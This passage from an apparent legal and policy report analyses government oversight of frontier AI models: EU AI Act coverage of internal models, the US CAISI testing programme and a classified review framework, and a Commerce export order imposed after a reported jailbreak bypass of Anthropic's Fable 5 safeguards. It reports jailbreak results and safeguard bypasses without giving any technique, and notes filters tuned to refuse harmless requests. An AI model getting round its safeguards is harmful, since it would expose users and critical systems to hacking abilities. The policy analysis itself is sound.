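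Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, centered on when a company puts something on the market. In his view, experts have not agreed on how the Commission's powers apply to a model still in testing. Article 55 might mean only that a developer must consider the development risks of a model it later sells.

The exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception probably adds little to the Commission's case. Although the agents reached real organisations, the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a deliberate trial better than an accident.

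Whether the Act covers an internal model may depend more on how the company used it than on the Act's definitions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases, and quotes OpenAI's technical report as stating that an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, identified four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only in-house, and examined the exemptions as possible objections. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, suggests that a company's internal use of its own model can count as putting the model on the market if that use is essential to a product the company sells. A model that helped to build or test a commercial product might qualify, but a pure experiment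 probably would not.

The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on models the companies already sell. It could argue that the incidents revealed a weakness in a company's safety practices and that the company should then have updated the risk assessments for its released models. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents.

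Neither company has publicly relied on the research exemption against the Commission. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), the latter a member of the Commission's scientific panel, argue that the Act required this report but warn that it may not require reports of future incidents. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, and according to Soares, the Commission has said that it should have. It would be a little awkward for OpenAI to argue that the Act does not apply after reporting an incident under it, although a company can file a report out of caution.

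A company could test the exemption early by asking the court to annul an information request, which probably has binding effects because ignoring it can lead to a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to theirs, so the first ruling on the exemption will probably not come until the Commission issues an order or imposes a fine.

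## The American programme for testing frontier AI models

No American statute gives the government the European Commission's power to demand a frontier AI model for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that developers share with it or that anyone can download, and for years its results had no formal consequences. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified test to determine which new models the government would ask to see before release. The government has refused to publish the framework it uses to review those models.

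### Published scores

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, reports that by May 2026 the leading developers were giving CAISI models voluntarily. CAISI had no power to delay a release.

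Its main public reports since then concern Chinese models, which the administration told it to evaluate in the AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

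Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that the report "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests do not support a claim about foreign AI in general, because they covered only one foreign developer, DeepSeek. DeepSeek would still struggle to sue, because the report, like the respirator guide, bans nothing. Lutnick's words would help DeepSeek argue that the publicity was meant as a punishment, but the company would probably also have to show that the figures were false.

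In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* suggest that the difference comes largely from the choice of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
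| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek's model nearly keeps up on the first three, which are public. It falls far behind on the other two, which CAISI developed itself.

CAISI calculated the overall score with a form of item response theory, the exam-scoring technique from the truck study, treating models as students and tasks as questions. On the scale CAISI used, the formula is roughly:

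chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time has a difficulty of 800. GPT-5.5, with an ability of 1260, would solve it about 93% of the time.

If this score ever had legal consequences, CAISI could defend it fairly well. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that the model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's best objection would be that CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and that a different weighting would produce a different gap.

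CAISI has also tested the Kimi models of Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model was the most capable from China when it was released in November 2025. CAISI continued its reports after the June 2026 order, completing the *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July and later issuing preliminary results for Kimi K3.

The Kimi K3 results rest on less evidence. NIST disclosed that the model's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. If a model passes half of 41 pass-or-fail tasks, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. With 285 tasks, the size of CAISI's own hacking benchmark, it would be about 6. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed pointed out that the later steps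 take more work, so these figures do not mean that Kimi K3 is 60% as capable as the American models.

CAISI's scores can affect developers' business more directly under its March 2026 procurement agreement with the General Services Administration. According to NIST, the agreement covers USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and use AI models. A developer that lost a federal contract because of a score could protest the award.

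### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold that a model must cross to be a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The order requires the departments to consult NIST but does not mention CAISI.

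The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help select "trusted partners", which receive it early so they can strengthen their defences.

The government's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before ordinary customers do. A developer that gave the government 30 days and its partners another 45 would comply with the order and release the model to ordinary customers after 75 days.

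Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If an official told a company that it needed approval to release a model, the company could cite this clause to show that the order gave the official no such power. Under a separate clause, standard in such orders, the order creates no enforceable rights. A developer therefore could not sue merely because the government kept a model for 40 days, but it could still argue that officials had broken a statute or the Constitution.

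### What is documented and what is reported

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. The best evidence about the framework comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that campaigns against authoritarian government. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records that the government gave the group in October. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects press accounts that add more, based mostly on unnamed sources.

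| | Government documents | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Seven pages, dated 31 July 2026 | Selected companies reviewed it at the White House on 4 August |
| Models | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security |
| Review | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | 30 days in a high-security environment, with logged access and limits on the developer's own staff |
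| Trusted partners | 28 messages to AI developers, from 25 June to 17 September, identify them | Officials will not name them or say whether they include foreign governments |

The earliest of the 28 messages predates the framework by five weeks, so the government was apparently clearing customers for early access to a covered model before it had finished the rules for doing so.

The day after the White House meeting, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the report is right, CAISI publishes scores for Chinese open models while other officials review American closed models in private. A developer of closed models could call this arbitrary, since an equally capable open model would face no review even though nobody can recall it after release.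 The government could answer that a Chinese company is unlikely to hand over its model a month early.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

In late June OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models, including GPT-5.6, to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy, citing CNBC, says OpenAI did so at the government's request, without a public order. CNBC's story appeared on 26 June, a day after the earliest of the withheld messages and two weeks after the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic. The government's list does not show whether the earliest message went to OpenAI.

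OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 in response to a government request whose wording and legal basis are unknown. If the government had issued an order, OpenAI could have asked a court to review it, but a court has very little to examine when OpenAI accepted a request.

### The information lawsuit

In August, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and asked who was taking part and what law authorised the scheme. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The parties reached an agreement that month, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government did so despite the agreement.

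The government cited three exemptions for the framework itself. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information. In August, however, an official told Axios that not being classified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" such material to everyone. Agencies may classify a document after someone requests it, but they must follow stricter rules, and a judge will probably ask when and why they classified it.

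The exemption for internal communications also seems a poor fit, because the framework is finished and some companies have seen it. The privilege for presidential communications, which falls within that exemption, can protect finished documents, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to apply it to a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely within the government. The remaining exemption relies on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats, and would suit a company's report of a software flaw better than rules the government wrote.

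The government has a stronger case for withholding the 28 messages, which it says draw on confidential customer lists that developers supplied. The only document it identified on legal authority was a draft of the executive order from 24 May. There may be no separate legal analysis of the framework, or an office outside the lawsuit may hold one.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions as of early November. A victory for Protect Democracy would make the framework's text public but would not decide whether the framework is lawful.

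### Could a developer challenge a designation?

No developer is known to have sued over a model's designation as a covered frontier model. The order gives that decision to the NSA's director, and the NSA is an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. Nobody else has to approve the designation, so it seems to meet the first condition for final agency action, which is that the action completes the agency's decision-making.

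The requirement of legal consequences is much harder to meet. A company whose model is designated by the NSA may release it to everyone the next day without breaking the order. The finding in *Hawkes* denied the landowners a legal safe harbour, whereas a developer whose model falls below the threshold gains no advantage over other developers. On the order's text alone, a court would probably dismiss the case.

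A purchasing rule could change this, as the workplace rules did in the dioxin case. For example, a regulation might bar agencies from buying a covered model that had not gone through the review. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and becoming trusted partners. A written rule to that effect would give a developer a good argument for finality, but an official's unwritten preference would be much harder to prove.

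The unpublished framework may already contain terms with legal effect. If a developer signs an agreement not to release a covered model for 30 days, a designation triggers a contractual duty to delay release. In a legal challenge, the developer might then have to rely on the contract, and a court could find that it had accepted the consequences voluntarily.

A developer could also argue that the framework is binding in practice. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed guidance on pollution permits, despite a disclaimer that it was not binding, because officials treated it as binding. A developer relying on that case would need evidence that officials did not accept refusals. Even then, it might not be able to challenge the lack of notice and comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function from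 this requirement.

Courts can review government decisions that rely on classified evidence, but such cases are harder for challengers to win. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the loss of two foreign pilots' certificates after reading classified evidence that the pilots never saw. The challenger did better in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), which involved a Chinese-owned company that the President had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The same court held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. But Ralls had lost property, whereas an AI developer loses nothing comparable if a designation leaves it free to sell its model.

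A developer might therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which tasks the model had solved or how many attempts it got. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the government could avoid much of this problem by briefing the developer's employees who have security clearances. A judge reading the file alone, without a technical expert from the developer's side, would struggle to spot a badly designed hacking test.

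Another obstacle is that a 30-day delay will normally end before a court can rule on it. Courts sometimes decide such cases anyway when the dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon to litigate. A company that releases several models a year could make that argument, but by then it would have lost sales it could not recover.

### When a request becomes a threat

The Supreme Court has long treated some informal requests as coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but its letters thanked the distributors for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the notices. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though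 the distributor was legally free to ignore the letters.

The current test comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the gun group claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. The test is whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood to convey a threat of government punishment for speech. Courts consider the official's power, the wording of the communication and the recipient's reaction.

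The context would help a developer challenge a request like the one OpenAI received. The Commerce Department had just given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, so another developer could infer what might follow a refusal. But the government may lawfully ask for cooperation, even from a company it has the power to regulate. A judge would want to read the wording of the request. "Please consider waiting while hospitals patch their systems" is persuasion, but it looks like a threat if a reference to export controls follows.

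Both precedents concern free speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. Some courts have protected computer source code, which people write and read. A trained model consists largely of billions of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret, so its developer would have a weaker claim to protection. If a court rejected that claim, the developer would have to argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers, and that argument, too, would require evidence of what they did.

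A customer excluded from the trusted partners could have more reason to sue than a developer does. A security firm whose rival received a model six weeks earlier might lose business, and it would not risk a working relationship with the White House by suing. It would have to show that the government, not the developer, had excluded it. Under the order, the two select partners jointly, and the government is withholding the messages that might show who decided.

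### Licensing without law, or useful informality

Critics say the administration has built a licensing system without asking Congress. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls it a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also uses the phrase "de facto" licensing and says it is unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies.

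Calling the framework "licensing" overstates what the documents show, since a licence is a permission that a company needs by law. But OpenAI's limited release shows that the government can get a similar result by asking. The framework also compares poorly with licensing in one respect, because a company that is refused a licence normally receives a decision, reasons and a chance to appeal.

The case for keeping testing informal starts from the government's lack of a clear mandate to require it. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier reviewed the statutes that might let a President compel testing. The likeliest was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government give its own orders priority, support the production of critical goods and gather information about industry. President Biden had relied on it for AI testing requirements in 2023. Ball and Frazier thought that its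 information-gathering power was meant for finding weak points in supply chains and did not comfortably extend to making a company hand over a model. A voluntary window of two or three weeks needed no new law.

They argued that developers would have good reason to agree. If a company released a model with strong hacking abilities a few days before an election, and somebody then broke into a county's voting systems, the company would wish it had warned the government first. Under their proposal, CAISI would test the model, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect themselves.

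An informal process is also faster than notice and comment, which often takes a year or more, while developers release new models every few months. A developer could use a published hacking threshold to work out how to score just below it, and a description of what a new model can break into might help attackers before defenders have finished patching.

These reasons justify classified test questions better than a secret framework, since a developer cannot train a model to exploit a rule about who logs access to it. Ball and Frazier's plan relied on "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations", which the order replaced with classified ones. Their article therefore supports the voluntary part of the American programme more than the secret part. The government could publish how long the review lasts, how it selects partners and a procedure for disputing a designation without revealing any test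 questions.

### Audits and a proposed statute

On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making further voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

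An auditor hired by a company is not a government agency, so a company that received a bad audit would have to rely on its contract with the auditor. The accord's promises may still have legal force in other ways. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include one that advertised an audit it never commissioned. In a negligence case, a jury might treat the accord's standards as evidence of what a careful developer does, much as official safety data may now influence what juries expect of freight brokers.

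The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal statute, would create a formal procedure for restricting models. The government would have to make written findings, and each restriction would have an expiry date. The developer would get a hearing at which the government carried the burden of proof, and a court could review the outcome. The written findings would give the judge something to examine, and the express right of review would largely remove the dispute about finality.

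The burden of proof might make the most difference. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced on whether a model could break into a hospital's network unaided. The agency would probably win an ordinary challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act if it had considered the evidence and explained its decision, but it would lose at a hearing where the government had to prove the danger.

In return, developers would have to accept a power to restrict their models, which the June order expressly disclaims. A company that expects the government's requests to stay modest may prefer the present arrangement, though one that has already received a 90-minute deadline may not. The bill's hearing would also help a developer much less if the evidence stayed classified and nobody on its side could see it, so the rules on security clearances for its lawyers and engineers could matter as much as the burden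 of proof.

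## The export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In most of the older fields, months or years passed between a test result and its legal consequences, but for Anthropic the gap was about a day. On 11 June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told the US government that his researchers had found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. By the next evening the Commerce Department had imposed an export control, and Anthropic responded by shutting the model down worldwide.

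### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is for the general public and has safeguards that block risky requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. No tester found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

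Amazon's researchers then reported a bypass. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

At 1 p.m. on 12 June the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It barred any foreign person from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m.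 it had cut off everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June Commerce lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. It removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

### What each side says happened

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version on X. He said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it "reluctantly" issued the order after he refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of talks.

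Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without any bypass.

Both accounts of the sequence of events can be true. Anthropic probably did receive a warning and refuse to act on it, but the warning came on the same day as the order. The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was and whether a few hours on the telephone gave the company a fair chance to respond.

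The administration's reasons for the order also varied. Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access, though Anthropic says the White House never raised this. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Amazon's finding may therefore have been only part of the reason for the order.

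### The letter and its legal basis

An *is-informed letter* tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item or transaction. Commerce normally uses these letters to stop an American firm from supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). They take effect at once, without notice and comment, and the government does not publish them. The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg obtained and published on 16 June, was far broader than usual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

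Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing ten days earlier, but the disclaimer applies only to its own section of the order. Commerce relied on older export law.

The first provision it cited, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security and lets it do so temporarily by "informing a person that a license is required". That wording supports the use of a letter. But the provision, as FindLaw prints it, covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) describes a process involving several departments and a public comment period.

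Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, testified in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said other departments sign off on licence applications but not on is-informed letters. His testimony does not show that anyone had first identified the models under subsection (a).

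The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter nevertheless covered all foreign nationals and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Under the letter, even a Canadian lawyer who wanted to draft a contract with Fable needed a licence.

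Commerce could answer that somebody in Moscow can use an account opened in Toronto. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but says a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent. The argument is also too broad, since it would let Commerce close almost any sensitive online service to every foreigner.

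### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Sending an item abroad is an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. A person who uses Fable sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on those servers.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates the things that Commerce might be trying to control:

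| Target | Who receives it | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic employees who work with them | Good, but ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Users who get past the safeguards | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Access to the running model | Every user | Doubtful |

The letter, by Mayer Brown's reading, treats access itself as a release. Commerce's own guidance contradicts that. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. In a rule from 2016, it said that potential access to technology is not a release either. The House passed a bill in January, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce power over remote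 access, which suggests that many members thought it had none. (A bill that has not become law is weak evidence of what an older statute means.)

Commerce's most interesting reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This gives the user some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this, so it would struggle to deny that the risk is real.

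The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. If that kind of extraction doesn't count, it is hard to see why distillation should. Distillation also requires huge numbers of prompts, so the risk would justify limits on heavy users more easily than a ban on a single question.

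Commerce could avoid the dispute about access by arguing instead that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they help people build or use hacking tools. But the letter named the models, not dangerous answers, and it did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to make. Commerce would also have to explain why it banned harmless answers. Its best explanation would be that the safeguards could not reliably separate them from the dangerous ones, and it would need good evidence about the bypass to support that.

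Anthropic might also rely on an exemption for published software. The exemption fits Fable, which was open to the public, much better than Mythos. Even for Fable the argument is awkward, because Anthropic would be claiming both that it had published the model and that no user ever received it. A court would let the company argue the two points as alternatives. A developer whose weights anyone can download would have an easier case.

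Lawyers disagreed about the order's overall strength. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who commented on the letter, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

### Why review is hard

The export control statute blocks the usual way of making these arguments. Its section on administrative procedure (Justia, *Administrative procedure*, 2024) exempts Commerce's work under the statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on notice and comment and on judicial review. A 1979 export statute contained a similar exemption. Under the current exemption, a company cannot ask a court to set aside an is-informed letter as arbitrary and capricious, and it loses the normal right to have the court judge the decision on the administrative record. In an ordinary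 case, the shifting explanations for the June order would have been a serious problem for Commerce.

The statute makes an exception for civil penalties, which require a hearing. A company could ignore a letter and defend itself when Commerce tried to fine it. Few companies would do this, because wilfully breaking the rules is also a crime.

A company can still claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers that Congress gave them. The D.C. Circuit considered such a claim under the export statute in *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), but FedEx lost because it had not shown the extreme and obvious error that these claims require. In 2025 the Supreme Court likened them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. This standard makes *Loper Bright* much less useful, because a judge would read the statute independently but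 still uphold the order unless Commerce had plainly broken the statute. The dispute over remote access may be too uncertain to meet that test. The missing identification process is probably a better argument, because the statute spells out that process.

Constitutional claims also remain available. Anthropic could argue that it was denied due process because it lost valuable business without seeing the evidence or getting a real chance to answer, and the government would reply that an emergency justified acting first. Anthropic could also raise a free speech claim, as challengers to export controls on encryption software did in the 1990s. A retaliation claim would cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order, although Sacks denied that the order was linked to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In that dispute, Anthropic won on both retaliation and due process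 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic did not sue over the export order. Its most powerful models were offline while it was preparing to go public, and even a fast lawsuit might have taken longer than the talks did. The company trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to giving government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, sharing information about serious bypasses, and supplying staff and computing power for joint research.

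No statute required those promises, and no judge examined them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. A developer could quote him as evidence that the voluntary testing programme was coercive.

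### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to vacate the order. The American company makes litigation software, has employees in Canada, and had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that it planned to seek an injunction. Legion says it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded both the export statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

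Legion probably had standing when it filed. The order directly covered its foreign employees in Canada. Its American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to shut the model down for everyone, but the threat of prosecution left Anthropic little choice, which is probably enough coercion under *Bennett v. Spear*.

Legion also says that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which the emergency powers statute protects from presidential control. Commerce cited the export statute instead, but that statute generally bars controls on the same materials. Legion would still have to persuade the judge that a model that answers prompts counts as informational material, as a book or film does.

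The larger problem for Legion's case is that the government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot once they have no remedy left to grant, and cancelling the order would not recover Legion's lost business. Legion could argue that the government should not avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order it can still reissue, and Kessler's testimony would support that argument. No ruling or dismissal in the case had been reported by early December 2026.

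### The evidence behind the order

The finding came from Amazon, which had several interests in the outcome. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and provides much of the company's computing power, but it also develops its own models. Its investment gave it good reason not to exaggerate the finding. Still, a public body would normally have to consider such ties before appointing an outside tester, as the European Commission must under its new rules.

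Nobody has established whether Amazon was testing for the government. A source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the White House had requested the tests or Amazon had run them on its own initiative. If officials did request the tests, they did so without any published rules for conducting such an evaluation.

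It is also unclear whether an official body repeated the test before Commerce acted. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for that work. He did not say that CAISI had reproduced Amazon's result, which it would have had about a day to do.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Commerce imposed the order over safeguards that its own experts rated highly. But CAISI has not published this assessment, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

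A tester can know whether a bypass is dangerous only by comparing what it enables with what attackers can already do. Suppose a bypass lets Fable find 40 of 50 hidden flaws in a set of programs. The bypass adds very little to attackers' abilities if a weaker public model finds 38 without a bypass, but a great deal if that model finds only five.

Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind after the order and found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could match what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic made the first of these assessments and chose the person who made the second. The comparison covers only the examples in the report, so it cannot rule out that the same technique would have produced something worse.

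*Who pulls the plug*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argued that Anthropic could not call its model uniquely dangerous and also say that the bypass gave no meaningful advantage over other models. The two claims are less contradictory than they sound, because Anthropic had set Fable's filters to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin. A user could therefore get past a filter without reaching the dangerous abilities behind it. The government could reasonably worry that one way past the filter would lead to others, but Amazon's report would not by itself prove that prediction.

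Commerce has not published the standard it applied. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", which defines the threshold in terms of the restricted product. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls that standard unattainable with current technology, and the filter introduced before Commerce lifted the order did not meet it. Commerce also eased the controls on Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable, so who the users were must have mattered as well as how strong the filters were.

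Anthropic has since started to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves for the attacker, and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about specific criteria and not just the word "serious". But developers have an interest in a lenient scale, so a regulator should not adopt their draft without outside testing.

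During the talks that Friday, Anthropic had to argue about evidence it had not formally received. It reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. A maker of household goods normally gets 15 days and a summary before the American product safety agency names it in a warning. Fifteen days would be far too long if attackers were already exploiting a dangerous bypass. But Commerce could have limited its order to a week and given Anthropic the report. During that week, it could have asked CAISI to repeat Amazon's test on Fable and a few weaker models, so that the department had its own result to defend when the order expired.

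## The Pentagon's supply chain risk finding against Anthropic

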